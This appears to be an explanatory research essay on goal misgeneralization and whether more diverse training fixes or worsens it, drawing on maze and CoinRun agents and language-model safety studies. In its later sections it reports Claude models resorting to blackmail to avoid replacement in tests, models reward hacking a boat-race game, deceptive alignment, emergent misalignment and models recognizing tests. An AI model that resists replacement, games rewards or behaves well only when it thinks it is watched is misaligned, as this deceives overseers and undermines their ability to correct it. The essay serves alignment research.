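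Armstrong and colleagues tested two ways of using the candidates. In the first, the agent tried to maximize the average of both, with no human help, and got the coin in 65.42% of 50,000 test levels. In the second, the agent would show a person two images, each typical of what one candidate rewards, and the person would pick the right one. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward, and got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. The ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13%, and the simple policy that ignores the screen got it in 55.50%. In one level, the ordinary agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin.

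The one choice by a person seems to have improved the result by about six percentage points, though some of that gain may come from the extra training that followed. The better agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Armstrong and colleagues' paper doesn't describe the algorithm in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

CoinRun also suits averaging over candidate goals, because an agent can often collect the coin on its way to the end of the level. If touching either a gem or a line ended the episode, the agent could not satisfy both candidate goals, and it could find out which one was intended only by asking someone.

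ACE still needs variation that separates the intended goal from the proxy, which it got from 50 new levels with the coin in random places. But it doesn't need a correct reward in those levels. This could help when new situations are easy to record but hard to score. For the agent with the misleading partner, someone would still have to record episodes in which the partner is wrong. For Alice's assistant, suitable data would not exist until the pandemic began.

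## The argument that diversity makes the problem worse

Variation that misses the relevant feature leaves a proxy goal in place. It might also do harm, because an agent from a richer training environment may pursue its proxy goal more skillfully, in more situations or on a larger scale. Four different claims support this view:

- Diverse training gives an agent capabilities that survive a change of setting. Langosco and colleagues list this as a precondition of goal misgeneralization.
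- Diverse environments favor *learned optimizers*, which are trained models that themselves search for actions that serve an internal goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue for this on theoretical grounds.
- More complex environments contain more proxy goals and reward agents for adopting them ready-made, as Hubinger and colleagues also argue.
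- Training on many tasks favors goals of wide scope. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider this possible, though they think such goals are more likely to arise in another way.

### Skills that survive a change of setting

Agents trained with little variety tend to memorize sequences of actions. When something changes, those sequences stop working and the agents fail at every goal, including the proxy. Langosco and colleagues consider diverse training a weak condition for goal misgeneralization, because almost every real-world problem requires it anyway.

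Recent experiments on task breadth support the claim that diversity makes capabilities more robust. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the number of tasks in the recorded data used to train models, while keeping the test tasks the same. Models trained on a single task did well on it but poorly on the test tasks. With more training tasks, test performance rose in every environment before leveling off. In one environment, test performance kept rising even as performance on the training tasks got worse.

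*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) also reports that agents' performance dropped less when they moved from one distribution of tasks to another if their training had been more diverse, whether in layouts or in task structure. But when agents had to keep learning on a series of new distributions, a small amount of diversity helped and a large amount hindered learning.

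Ngo and colleagues describe how better capabilities could lead to worse outcomes. An agent might plan with two learned models, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that predicts the reward for each outcome. If the reward model is systematically wrong, improving the other model makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcomes. A CoinRun agent built this way could learn from 100,000 levels exactly how far it can jump and still learn nothing about whether the reward comes from the coin or the wall beside it.

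However, an agent needs the same competence to pursue the intended goal in a new setting. Langosco and colleagues stress that their preconditions are not sufficient, and that the outcome depends mostly on whether the network and training algorithm favor the proxy. Diverse training can also improve skill and correct the goal at the same time, as it did when Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese at random in every training maze.

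### Fewer failures can include more goal failures

More diverse training can make things better by one measure and worse by another. We could measure how often an agent fails at all, how often it fails by pursuing a wrong goal, or how much harm its failures do.

Let c be the probability that an agent is competent in a new situation, and let w be the probability that it pursues a wrong goal there if it is competent. Then:

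- the probability of a capability failure is 1 − c
- the probability of a goal failure is c · w
- the probability of any failure is 1 − c + c · w.

More levels and more tasks mainly raise c, at least up to a point. Separating variation lowers w.

Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose that c is 0.4 and w is 0.25 after narrow training, and that c is 0.9 and w is 0.2 after diverse training. In 1,000 new situations, we would expect these results:

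| | Narrow training | Diverse training |
|---|---|---|
| Capability failures | 600 | 100 |
| Goal failures | 100 | 180 |
| All failures | 700 | 280 |
| Successes | 300 | 720 |

Diverse training cuts total failures by more than half and makes a competent agent slightly less likely to have a wrong goal. But goal failures rise from 100 to 180 because the agent is competent much more often. For goal failures to fall, diverse training would have to bring w, the probability that a competent agent has a wrong goal, below 0.1/0.9, or about 11%.

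Experiments that report only average performance, like the two on task breadth, can't reveal such an increase. They could rule it out only if total failures fell below the earlier number of goal failures, which is 100 in this example.

Whether diverse training reduces total harm depends on how much worse a goal failure is than a capability failure. If a capability failure does 1 unit of harm and a goal failure does 2, diverse training reduces total harm from 800 units to 460. If a goal failure does 10 units, diverse training raises total harm from 1,600 units to 1,900. The two kinds of training are equally harmful when a goal failure does 6.25 times as much harm as a capability failure.

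This ratio varies a lot between environments. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin earns zero, just like one that gets stuck at the start, but in the colored spheres environment, an agent that follows a misleading partner does far worse than one that stands still.

The potential harm also grows with the agent's skill. Ngo and colleagues imagine a system that has learned two goals, to be honest and to make as much money as possible. Suppose its learned concept of honesty differs slightly from ours. The more new ways of making money it can find, the more likely it is that some will fit its concept of honesty but not ours.

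### Why diverse environments might favor learned optimizers

Diversity could also change how an agent chooses its actions. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its inventor did the searching for a good design.

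Training is an optimizer, since it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. If the resulting network runs a search of its own, it is a learned optimizer, or *mesa-optimizer* in the paper's terms. For example, an agent that compares possible routes through an unfamiliar maze and picks the shortest one to the cheese is an optimizer, while an agent with a fixed habit for each type of junction is not.

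Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why diversity might favor the second kind of agent. An environment consists of N instances, each of which requires a completely different policy. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit cuts the set of remaining candidates in half. Training supplies P bits in total, which can go toward two things:

- **Search:** giving the agent a search procedure that contributes x bits whenever it runs. This costs f(x) bits of training.
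- **Tuning:** adjusting the agent's behavior directly. The remaining P − f(x) bits have to cover all N instances, so each instance gets (P − f(x))/N.

The search procedure runs anew in each instance and contributes all of its x bits there. The total for each instance is therefore

(P − f(x))/N + x.

The model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total as large as possible, with f(x) no larger than P.

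To illustrate, let P = 100 and f(x) = x². These choices don't come from the paper. The total is largest when 1 − 2x/N = 0, so x = N/2. This holds until x reaches 10, when the search procedure uses up all 100 bits.

| Instances (N) | Bits from search (x) | Bits from tuning, per instance | Total per instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With two instances, almost all of the performance comes from tuned habits, but with 20, all of it comes from search. A bit of tuning helps in only one instance, while a bit of search helps in all of them, so as the number of instances, N, grows, it becomes worth using more training to gain each additional bit of search.

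Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and they acknowledge that N depends on how we divide an environment into instances. One assumption is that every instance needs a completely different policy. Jumping over a pit works much the same way in every CoinRun level, so 100,000 levels don't amount to an N of 100,000. Adding tasks that need different skills probably raises N more than adding levels of the same game.

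The model also leaves out how training finds a search procedure. Training usually improves a network in small steps, and a partial search procedure may perform no better than none. In that case, training might never produce a learned optimizer, even if one would perform best.

A learned optimizer might also arise without any diversity. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a single long, complicated maze. A general procedure for solving mazes would be shorter than a list of every correct turn, so training that strongly favors simple solutions could produce the general procedure even though the agent only encounters one maze.

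There is little direct evidence either way. Hubinger and colleagues gave no examples of learned optimizers, because they expected them mainly in more advanced systems and there was no precise general definition to test for. Ngo and colleagues cite later work by von Oswald and colleagues, who reverse-engineered transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and found a simple optimization procedure inside. This suggests that training can produce learned optimizers, but it doesn't show whether diversity makes them more common.

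### A search procedure can serve the right goal

Even if the model is correct, it predicts that training will produce optimizers, not that they will have the wrong goals. In the formula, x measures how much an agent searches, and no term depends on what it searches for.

In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and all the doors in training are red. A learned optimizer might search for doors or for red things, and the difference would show only if it encountered a blue door or a red object that wasn't a door. If training included doors of many colors, searching for red things would sometimes earn nothing. An agent that searched for doors would then probably be better at finding them in unfamiliar mazes than one that relied on habits.

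Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent can also pursue a wrong goal without being a learned optimizer, and they don't claim that their own agents run any internal search. A CoinRun agent could run past the coin just because it has a habit of moving right.

Search does affect what an agent does once it has a wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues expect a learned optimizer to serve its objective more reliably in new situations, because it works out its actions from that objective. In the earlier calculation, search would raise c, and probably the harm of each goal failure, but not necessarily w.

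### Keeping training tasks narrow

If diverse environments favor learned optimizers, developers could try to prevent them by training each system on a very narrow set of tasks. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building many separate AI services that together offer the capabilities of one general system. They say this might remain competitive with other approaches. Ngo and colleagues assume instead that developers will train a single large model on a wide range of tasks.

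Hubinger and colleagues also describe a drawback of narrow training in the same paper. If training contains too little information to distinguish the intended goal from the alternatives, many goals fit the training, and most of them are wrong. They call this a critical concern because it makes every other source of wrong goals worse. An agent that trains only on mazes with cheese in the corner has about as narrow a task as possible, and it still learns the wrong goal.

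Sometimes the training environment contains information about which goal is intended, but training can't use it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that can press a button to turn on a lamp after ten seconds, and that earns a reward when the lamp comes on. The delay shows that the reward depends on the lamp rather than the button. But an agent whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is to light the lamp would both press the button as often as they could. Training selects agents by what they do, so it wouldn't favor either. To distinguish them, the designer would have to include situations where pressing the button doesn't light the lamp.

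Narrow tasks can include this kind of variation. A designer could train an agent only to find cheese, but vary where the cheese is, what it looks like and what else is in the maze. If similar skills worked in all of these mazes, N would stay small in Hubinger and colleagues' model even though many proxy goals would fail. This is harder to arrange for a general assistant, which is meant to do many different tasks.

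### Ready-made proxies in complex environments

Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason why a learned optimizer might have proxy goals. An agent whose only goal is a distant outcome must work out, in each situation, which steps lead there. This takes computation and leaves room for mistakes. If training instead gives the agent proxy goals that usually lead to the outcome, it has in effect done some of this work in advance, and the agent can spend its computation on achieving those goals.

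In a more complex environment, a ready-made proxy saves more computation, and there are more potential proxies. Langosco and colleagues add that a proxy may be easier to learn because it uses simpler features, or because it comes up more often than the reward, as with keys that an agent collects for their own sake. They also cite Singh and colleagues (2010), who noted that agents with limited experience or computing power often get more of the true reward when they train on a proxy.

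All of this concerns complexity, which is different from diversity. A single huge level full of keys, doors, tools and enemies is complex but not diverse, while 100,000 small mazes with cheese in random places are diverse but fairly simple. Complexity and diversity often increase together, because new kinds of situations tend to involve new kinds of objects, but they can have opposite effects on proxy goals. Hubinger and colleagues say that a ready-made proxy helps only if its relationship to the intended outcome is fairly stable. Variation that separates the proxy from the intended outcome makes that relationship less stable.

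Suppose three features always accompany the reward in a simple game, and 30 do in a complex one. If the designer of the complex game then varies 29 of those 30 independently of the reward, only one perfect proxy is left, compared with three in the simple game. The example illustrates why the number of proxies in an environment matters less than the number that training fails to rule out.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that imperfect proxies can survive too, because a proxy that sometimes fails may still improve performance if it frees enough computation for better planning. This also complicates the use of penalties on long computations to discourage learned optimizers. Such a penalty makes search less likely, but if search arises anyway, the penalty favors proxies that are quick to pursue.

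Agents may also learn proxies before they learn the intended goal. Hubinger and colleagues reason that an agent with the intended goal needs to know how its actions affect the proxies and how the proxies affect the final outcome. Knowing how the proxies affect the outcome is useful only once the agent knows how to influence the proxies, so agents might become good at pursuing proxies first and perhaps adopt the intended goal later. This is consistent with Abdel Sadek and colleagues' game with the cheese and the dish, where longer training gradually reduced misgeneralization.

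The maze experiments show no obvious effect of complexity, since domain randomization needed about the same share of distinguishing levels in the simple corner game as in the more complicated Keys and Chests. But the games differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence.

### The analogy with evolution

Human evolution is the best-known illustration of these ideas. Evolution is like a training process that selects organisms for how well they spread their genes. In Hubinger and colleagues' account, the real world is so diverse that evolution can give plants only fairly simple fixed responses. Animals with nervous systems can find good actions for their situation, and humans can do so even in situations none of their ancestors encountered. But humans care about things like food, company and mates rather than how common their genes are, and some choose not to have children. So a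 diverse environment produced optimizers with proxy goals.

The analogy also illustrates why ready-made proxies are useful. Pain leads children to avoid stubbing their toes without any calculation. If they cared only about spreading their genes, Hubinger and colleagues note, they would first have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce their chances of reproducing twenty years later.

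Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny, and they point out an important difference. Early humans couldn't observe their genes or how their actions affected them. To give humans the goal of spreading their genes, evolution would have had to encode in DNA all the instructions for building a model of DNA into their brains. A maze agent can see the cheese, and training adjusts its network's parameters directly, so the intended goal should be much easier to learn.

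The analogy is also weaker evidence against diversity than it first seems. Our ancestors lived with many different climates, foods and predators, but they had nothing like modern contraception, which separates the proxy (sex) from the goal (having children). Their environment was like 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin always at the end, because little of its variation separated the two. Human evolution is a good example of how general variety can fail to prevent proxy goals. But we can't tell whether variety *caused* them, because we can't compare humans with a species that evolved in the same way in a less varied world.

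### Goals of wide scope

A wrong goal can do more harm if it applies more widely. Ngo and colleagues are most concerned about *broadly scoped goals*, which apply to long periods, large scales, many tasks or unprecedented situations. They say such goals might arise from training on a very broad distribution of data. But they think the goals are most likely to arise when a model generalizes beyond *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a general model to particular uses.

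OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, but it also followed instructions in French. One possible reason is that "follow instructions" is simpler for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English". If so, a preference for simple goals may lead to goals with wide scope even without broad fine-tuning.

A wider scope makes an agent more useful if it has learned the intended goal. People who write in French, for example, presumably want the model to follow their instructions too. But an agent that has learned a wrong goal can do more damage if it pursues that goal in more situations.

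Training on a wider range of tasks could also affect which wrong goals remain, leaving fewer overall but keeping the ones that apply most widely. Ngo and colleagues expect broader training to remove many of the coincidences that lead to wrong goals, but not necessarily all of them. For example, many real-world tasks require resources, so training might consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them. Broad training gives little support to a goal like heading for the corner, which helps in one maze task but is useless in most others.

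Separating variation could also help here. Designers could include tasks where acquiring more resources than necessary reduces the reward, just as mazes with many keys and few chests penalize an agent for collecting useless keys. This may not completely remove the goal of acquiring resources. Ngo and colleagues point out that a system could learn a goal that usually leads to reward, along with narrow exceptions for cases where it doesn't.

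More variation might do nothing to correct one kind of wrong goal. Suppose a system has a wrong goal that extends far beyond training, knows that it is in training and can plan ahead. It could then behave as its designers want because this makes them more likely to deploy it, and because training is less likely to change the goal of a system that already earns high reward. Ngo and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. Such a system would behave well in any training level where it expected bad behavior to lower its reward, no matter how varied the levels were.

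These training levels might not be "distinguishing", in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, because the best way to pursue the wrong goal in the long run would be to pursue the intended goal for now. Nothing suggests that the small game-playing agents have the knowledge or foresight to do this, so experiments with them can't show how likely it is. Ngo and colleagues present their argument as informal and in need of testing, and the relevant evidence comes from language models.

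### No direct test of task breadth

Researchers could test the effect of task breadth by training agents on different numbers of tasks while keeping one task's reward and test levels the same. For example, one group of agents could learn only to find cheese in the corner, and another could also learn to open chests and press buttons. The researchers would then move the cheese and count how often each group still went to the corner. No published experiment of this kind seems to exist.

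The closest evidence for this argument is Brown and Young's study of agents that learned to reach colored shapes. An agent trained only to reach a red cross had seen two features rewarded, the color red and the cross shape. An agent trained on a red cross and then on a black ring had seen four. Most agents ignored most of the objects in the test mazes, but agents trained on more distinct features tended to pursue more objects.

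Several things besides breadth might explain this result. Agents trained on two objects trained for twice as long as agents trained on one, and they earned rewards for a wider range of things. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each combination of objects. Pursuing more objects doesn't necessarily count as goal misgeneralization here either, because in most test mazes neither object was one the agent had learned to reach in training, so there was no correct choice. The result fits the idea that broader training leads to goals of wider scope, but it doesn't show whether those goals are more likely to be wrong.

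## Evidence from language models trained on many tasks

Language models provide only indirect evidence about how task breadth affects an agent's goals, even though they train on far more tasks than any maze agent. Developers rarely vary the training mix while keeping everything else the same. The reward is also often flawed, so a model that misbehaves may be reward hacking rather than misgeneralizing. Most studies count harmful or dishonest actions across a set of tests without checking whether one wrong goal explains them.

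In an early case that involved no flawed reward, Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher arithmetic examples that all had two unknowns. Gopher then asked needless questions about expressions with no unknowns, even though it had trained on a vast range of text and the prompt told it to give the value of the expression once it knew all the variables. The examples did not distinguish asking only when a variable is unknown from always asking before answering. Even one example without unknowns would have done so.

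### More training on a flawed reward

Later studies mostly involve reinforcement learning, where a flawed reward can produce similar behavior for a different reason. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) deliberately studies flawed rewards. It converts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text for language models. Some of these environments have both an observed reward, which the model receives, and a hidden score, which measures what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, the model earns observed reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden score depends on its progress around the track.

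The researchers trained four versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. All four scored badly on both measures before training. After training, the two largest had learned to step back and forth over a single arrow in Boat Race. This earned them about 22 points of observed reward, but their hidden score was close to 0 out of a possible 50 or so.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration. The model is competent enough to find the loop immediately and never tries a full lap, so training has nothing better to reinforce. In another environment, where the model isn't punished for taking a shortcut when a supervisor is absent, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the same outcome.

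The Boat Race reward may also have done little to change the models' behavior because, like the coin at the end of a CoinRun level, it barely distinguished two very different behaviors, in this case completing laps and following the loop. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the game. Its hidden score was about 48, but its observed reward was only about 24, hardly more than the reward for the loop.

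This study didn't vary how diverse the training was, so it doesn't directly support either view. But it shows, as the maze experiments suggested, that a model has to try the better behavior occasionally before training can reinforce it.

### Safe in chats, unsafe with tools

A failure of Anthropic's Claude 4 models may be the closest thing to goal misgeneralization in a widely used language model. In tests for *agentic misalignment*, the models worked as email agents at a fictional company and faced replacement. They sometimes tried to prevent it through blackmail or other harmful actions.

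Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the models' misbehavior: safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, training on other skills might have caused it, or safety training might not have covered this kind of situation. They think the lack of coverage is largely responsible, partly because further reinforcement learning improved the models' behavior. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools.

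If the researchers are right, the reward was not the main problem. Training was consistent both with behaving well everywhere and with behaving well only in ordinary chats. They suspect that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its good behavior seems to have depended partly on the name Claude, which rarely changed in safety training.

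To test whether variety would help, Kutasov and colleagues trained an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 on several mixes of reinforcement learning environments. The simplest mix contained harmful requests on many topics, with either no system prompt (the developer's instructions, which come before the conversation) or a short one. Other mixes added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts to some environments. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for them.

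With these additions, the model improved faster on three *honeypot* tests, which offer tempting opportunities to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The additions were separating variation, since a model that behaved well only when it had no tools could now lose reward. The result supports the hopeful view, though it's unclear how strongly. Kutasov and colleagues call the reduction in misbehavior substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" where they report the experiment.

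### Thousands of scenarios of the same kind

A more direct remedy is to train on scenarios that resemble the tests. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of such scenarios, each giving the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option. This only lowered the average rate of misbehavior on the honeypot tests from 22% to 15%.

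Improving the model's answers in the training transcripts helped more than training on the scenarios alone. The rate fell to about 3% when the model discussed its values and ethical reasons in the transcripts, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text. But training on honeypots brought no such improvement on a broader automated assessment that covered other kinds of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on these scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

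This resembles training on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin at the end. There were many scenarios, but they all had the same structure, so the model could learn to behave well in that kind of story without learning to behave well in general. The comparison between the two released models is weaker evidence because their training differed in many other ways.

The most efficient dataset in these experiments looked less like the tests. In it, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the model gives a careful answer. Training on about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) of this data reduced misbehavior as much as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots, and the resulting model also did better on the broader assessment. We can't credit the improvement to variety alone, because it also depended on how the answers were written. Claude normally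 rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, and when the researchers skipped this step, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases instead of about 1%.

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, varied the number of training tasks more systematically. They gave Qwen 3.6-27B a *model spec*, a document that describes how a model should behave, and had it produce its own safety training. The model wrote 935 short scenarios about ethical dilemmas and turned each into up to eight pairs of tasks. It then answered the tasks, graded its own answers and trained on the best ones. The scenarios stayed fixed while the researchers varied how many pairs the model used from each:

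| Task pairs per scenario | Unethical actions in agentic misalignment tests (%) | Compliance with harmful requests to use tools (score out of 100) | Responses that pursue power-seeking goals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 22.6 | 56.6 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 16.0 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 16.3 | 17.1 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 17.1 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 19.7 |

Most of the benefit came from the first pair, and adding more than two pairs brought no consistent gain. The first column averages only three scenarios, and most of the difference between one pair and two came from blackmail, which fell from 21.7% to 3.0%. Each model trained on its dataset once, so a larger dataset also meant longer training. Eight pairs did not do clearly better than two, which suggests that the model was not lacking more tasks from the same scenarios.

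This experiment varied something similar to the number of levels in CoinRun, and as in CoinRun, adding more training data of the same kind soon stopped helping. The number of scenarios stayed fixed, so the experiment can't show what adding scenarios would do.

The tasks also contained separating variation by design. Some were paired so that the two tasks differ in one decisive fact, such as whether someone has authorized an action, and call for different responses. A model that always refuses or always complies will fail one task in each pair. But every dataset in the comparison contained such pairs, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from them.

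The number of prompts is unlikely to have been decisive. Zhang and colleagues also had the same model write 14,976 prompts directly, covering the same subjects and dangers but without the scenarios, pairs or grading criteria. Fine-tuning on its answers to these prompts reduced unethical actions to 11.6%, while the full method reduced them to 3.8% with slightly fewer prompts.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that more varied safety data reliably helped monitoring models detect scheming, but had little effect on their detection of several other failures or even worsened it.

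### The same conversations with a different reward

In most of these experiments, the training data and the feedback changed together. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI separated the two in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They described fifteen desirable traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate difficult conversations about them in twelve domains, including health, law and engineering. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits.

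Compared with a model that received the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It did statistically significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three.

The researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for being helpful and following instructions in general. On ten representative evaluations, this model showed no significant improvement over ordinary training, while the model with the original reward improved significantly on seven. Adding varied and difficult situations therefore brought no measurable improvement without a reward that identified the better behavior in them. The hopeful argument has the same requirement, that the reward be correct in the levels where the goals lead to different behavior.

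Zhang and colleagues found something similar in their reinforcement learning experiments. Their reward combined a score for following the model spec with a score for meeting criteria written for each task. When they used only the first score, compliance with harmful requests rose from 22.6 to 26.7, above its level before training. When they used both, it fell to 14.9. Unethical actions rose from 9.0% to 20.3% when they skipped the step in which the model checked and revised its tasks.

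Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried a much narrower dataset, taking the 5% entirely from conversations about health, again with a reward for good behavior. They tested the model on other subjects, and it did better than the ordinary model on 17 of 19 evaluations. On one set of programming tasks that can't be solved honestly, the score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

This goes against the idea that good behavior appears only in domains that training covers. It resembles the result for CoinRun agents that trained with coins in the last fifth of the level and learned to collect them anywhere. In both cases, the learner adopted the wider goal its designers wanted, even though a narrower one also fit the training. But the training that included the health conversations wasn't narrow overall, because the other 95% of the data was the usual broad mix. The study doesn't compare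 models trained on mixes with a wider or narrower range of tasks.

### When bad behavior spreads

Harmful behavior can spread in the same way. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior also behaves badly in unrelated situations. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), its causes include training on insecure or buggy code, incorrect medical advice, and episodes of reward hacking.

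The effect of training on bad advice isn't goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because the training itself teaches something the designer doesn't want. It is still relevant to the concern that broad training leads to goals of wide scope. If a few thousand examples of bad advice can affect a model's behavior in general, keeping the final stage of training narrow doesn't protect against such goals. However, these models had already trained on an enormous range of text, so the experiments don't show that a system trained narrowly from the start would behave the same way.

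More varied harmful training might spread bad behavior further, but the effects of the amount and variety of data are hard to separate from the effect of how well the model learns them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment usually increases as the model's error on the harmful training data falls. So if a larger harmful dataset produces more misalignment, this may be because the model has learned the data better, not because the examples are more diverse.

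The choice of examples also matters. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, removing one selection of 20% of the harmful examples lowered the rate of misalignment by 5 percentage points, while removing another selection raised it by 10. Both selections were the same size, so the number of examples can't explain the difference.

Superficial features of the training data also affect misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misalignment dropped sharply when researchers changed the data's format from advice to coding, or the reverse, while keeping the content. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls emergent misalignment considerably more brittle than earlier work implied. At first, a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers evened out a superficial difference in the data, models again went back and forth between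 good and bad behavior as the training changed. An experiment that makes harmful data more diverse could easily change such features by accident.

So far, research on emergent misalignment shows that an unintended tendency can spread far beyond the tasks it was learned on, but not whether more diverse training makes this more likely.

### What the model learned earlier

If many goals fit the safety training, a model's earlier training may determine which one it adopts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a stage between pretraining and safety fine-tuning in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its model spec. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if these documents described different specs.

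Kutasov and colleagues used a similar method. They trained models on documents about Anthropic's written principles and on fictional stories about admirable AI systems, none of which were specifically about blackmail. The rate of blackmail in their tests fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Both results suggest that designers could make the intended goal easier for the model to adopt when the training data fit several goals, instead of finding every situation that separates the intended goal from its proxies. In one respect this is riskier than training on situations that separate the goals, because it relies on the model to generalize from the documents as the designers hope.

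Earlier training doesn't always have such an influence. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes small models trained on artificial tasks, some of which have a good and a bad variant. Raising the share of one variant in the original training from 32.5% to 100% had little effect on how widely misalignment on an easy task spread to other domains. This experiment varied the proportions of the training mix, not the number of tasks in it, and it would be too expensive to repeat with large language models. Brown and Young note that little is known in general about how a sequence of training stages shapes an agent's goals.

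### Learning to recognize tests

Given the improvements in chats, tools and honeypots, developers could go further and generate scenarios about the decisions that worry them most, such as whether to evade human control. They could vary the setting, length and details of each scenario. Zhang and colleagues' method already does some of this.

One objection is that such scenarios look artificial, so a model might learn to recognize them as tests. It could then behave well in situations it classifies as tests and differently in those it classifies as real. Almost every scenario that developers invent would reward this proxy goal as well as the intended one, so adding a thousand more would not separate the two. Separating them would require training situations that the model classifies as real, with correct rewards for its behavior there.

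Some commentators think that training on artificial honeypots has already made Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at recognizing tests. Kutasov and colleagues confirm that Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 are the only released Claude models trained on these honeypots, but this doesn't establish that the training had that effect.

Independent measurements are consistent with the suspicion but don't confirm it. *Propensity Inference* (2026) measured how often models from several companies suggested, unprompted, that they might be in a test. The most recent Claude models did so most often. Such remarks were more likely when the model's goal conflicted with what humans wanted, as one would expect if models associate these conflicts with tests. But neither goal conflicts nor threats to the model had more than about a twofold effect, which the researchers found surprisingly small. So models don't seem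 to recognize tests mainly by the dramatic features that honeypots share. Comparing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5, which didn't train on honeypots, would be informative, though other differences between the two could also affect the result.

The other evidence is also harder to interpret when models recognize tests. A model that scores 1% for misbehavior on a honeypot test may have learned to behave well or just to recognize honeypots. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios close to an evaluation can make misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer.

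One partial check is to test models in a wide range of new situations. After Claude's results on the original blackmail tests had improved, Anthropic's researchers simulated settings in which a failure by an AI agent could plausibly do harm and ran various models in them. They still found concerning behavior. This suggests that good results on a few well-known tests are weak evidence of how models behave in other situations, whether because models recognize those tests or because their training covered little else.

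Another approach is to measure how artificial a test seems to the model. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute collected records of real coding work their colleagues had done with Claude. They summarized the tasks and reran them in their testing software, alongside invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to sabotage research. They could then ask models to tell real use from testing. If a model identifies even the rerun real tasks as tests, something about the software is revealing that it is being tested. If it identifies only the invented scenarios as tests, those scenarios need to be more realistic.

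Developers could apply the same check to training scenarios before using them. The conversations in which users ask for advice about a dilemma might do well, since they resemble ordinary chats and the user, rather than the model, faces the temptation.
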